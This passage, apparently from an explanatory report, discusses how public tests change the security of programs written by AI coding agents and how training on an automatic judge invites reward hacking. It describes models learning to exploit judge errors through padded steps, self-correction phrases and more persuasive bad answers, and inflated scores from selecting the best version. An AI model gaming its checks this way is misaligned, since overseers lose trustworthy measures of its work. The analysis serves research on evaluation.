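The attacks gave less consistent results. Attacks on MiniMax-2.5's program for forwarding web requests succeeded 25% of the time when the agent had no public tests and 42% when it did. Li and colleagues suggest that repairs made to pass the tests can introduce new weaknesses. But the percentages appear to represent 3 and 5 of 12 attacks, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.67). The median model's forwarding program resisted every attack with or without public tests. Every program written with public tests also passed them the first time the researchers ran them, so the agent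 must have made any repairs earlier, while testing its own work.

The change was larger when Kimi-2.6 wrote a program that reassembles messages from fragments. Without tests, no model's version let through more than 9% of attacks. With tests, Kimi's three versions let through 22 of 25. They sorted and joined the fragments without checking for overlaps, although the instructions listed that rule. The public tests checked only that ordinary messages came out right.

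Three programs in each condition are still very few, and this is the most extreme of 60 combinations of model and program. For the median model, public tests hardly changed the success rate of attacks on any of the four programs. Overall, these tests seem to have reliably improved functions like those they tested and usually left security unchanged, with occasional serious exceptions.

Telling the model about a missing requirement had a more dependable effect. Even with a written list of security rules, all 42 address-lookup programs were open to one well-known attack that the list didn't mention. When Li and colleagues added a paragraph describing the defence, that attack's success rate fell from 100% to 34%. The success rate of another attack, which the list already covered, stayed at 24%.

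### When the careful check becomes the target

If a longer list of requirements improves a model, developers will want to train on the second-pass check. That can turn the check into another automatic score. It covers more of each answer than the old metric did, but it still makes errors, and once it supplies the reward, training favours answers that benefit from those errors, such as those with padded steps or self-correction phrases. If judges already give too much credit, training can add much more.

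Training can also invalidate corrections for the judge's errors, just as using the same error rates for two different models can. If the model's bad answers become more persuasive, the judge rejects fewer of them, and the old error rates no longer apply. Developers therefore need new human labels on the trained model's answers.

New labels can also be used to update the reward. In Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning, dividing the same amount of optimisation into *k* rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds β × d × ln k to the true reward. The new data correct errors that arise when answers drift away from the old data, but they don't remove regressional Goodhart. Similarly, in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a person who keeps changing the rewarded quantities can keep gaining value. Both results are theoretical and depend on simplifying assumptions.

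Training on an automatic check widens the gap less when the check has few errors to exploit. A model trained to write proofs in Lean can't earn the reward by skipping a step, so the main remaining risk is that the formal statement doesn't match the intended problem. Most other work has no check that complete, so developers who train on one check need a second that isn't used in the reward.

Even that separate check becomes less independent when it influences decisions. If a developer trains ten versions of a model and releases the one that scores best on the check, that version's score will be too high, for the same reason that the best of ten answers was overrated. The developer can still use the check to choose a version, but should then estimate that version's quality by having people mark its answers to new tasks.
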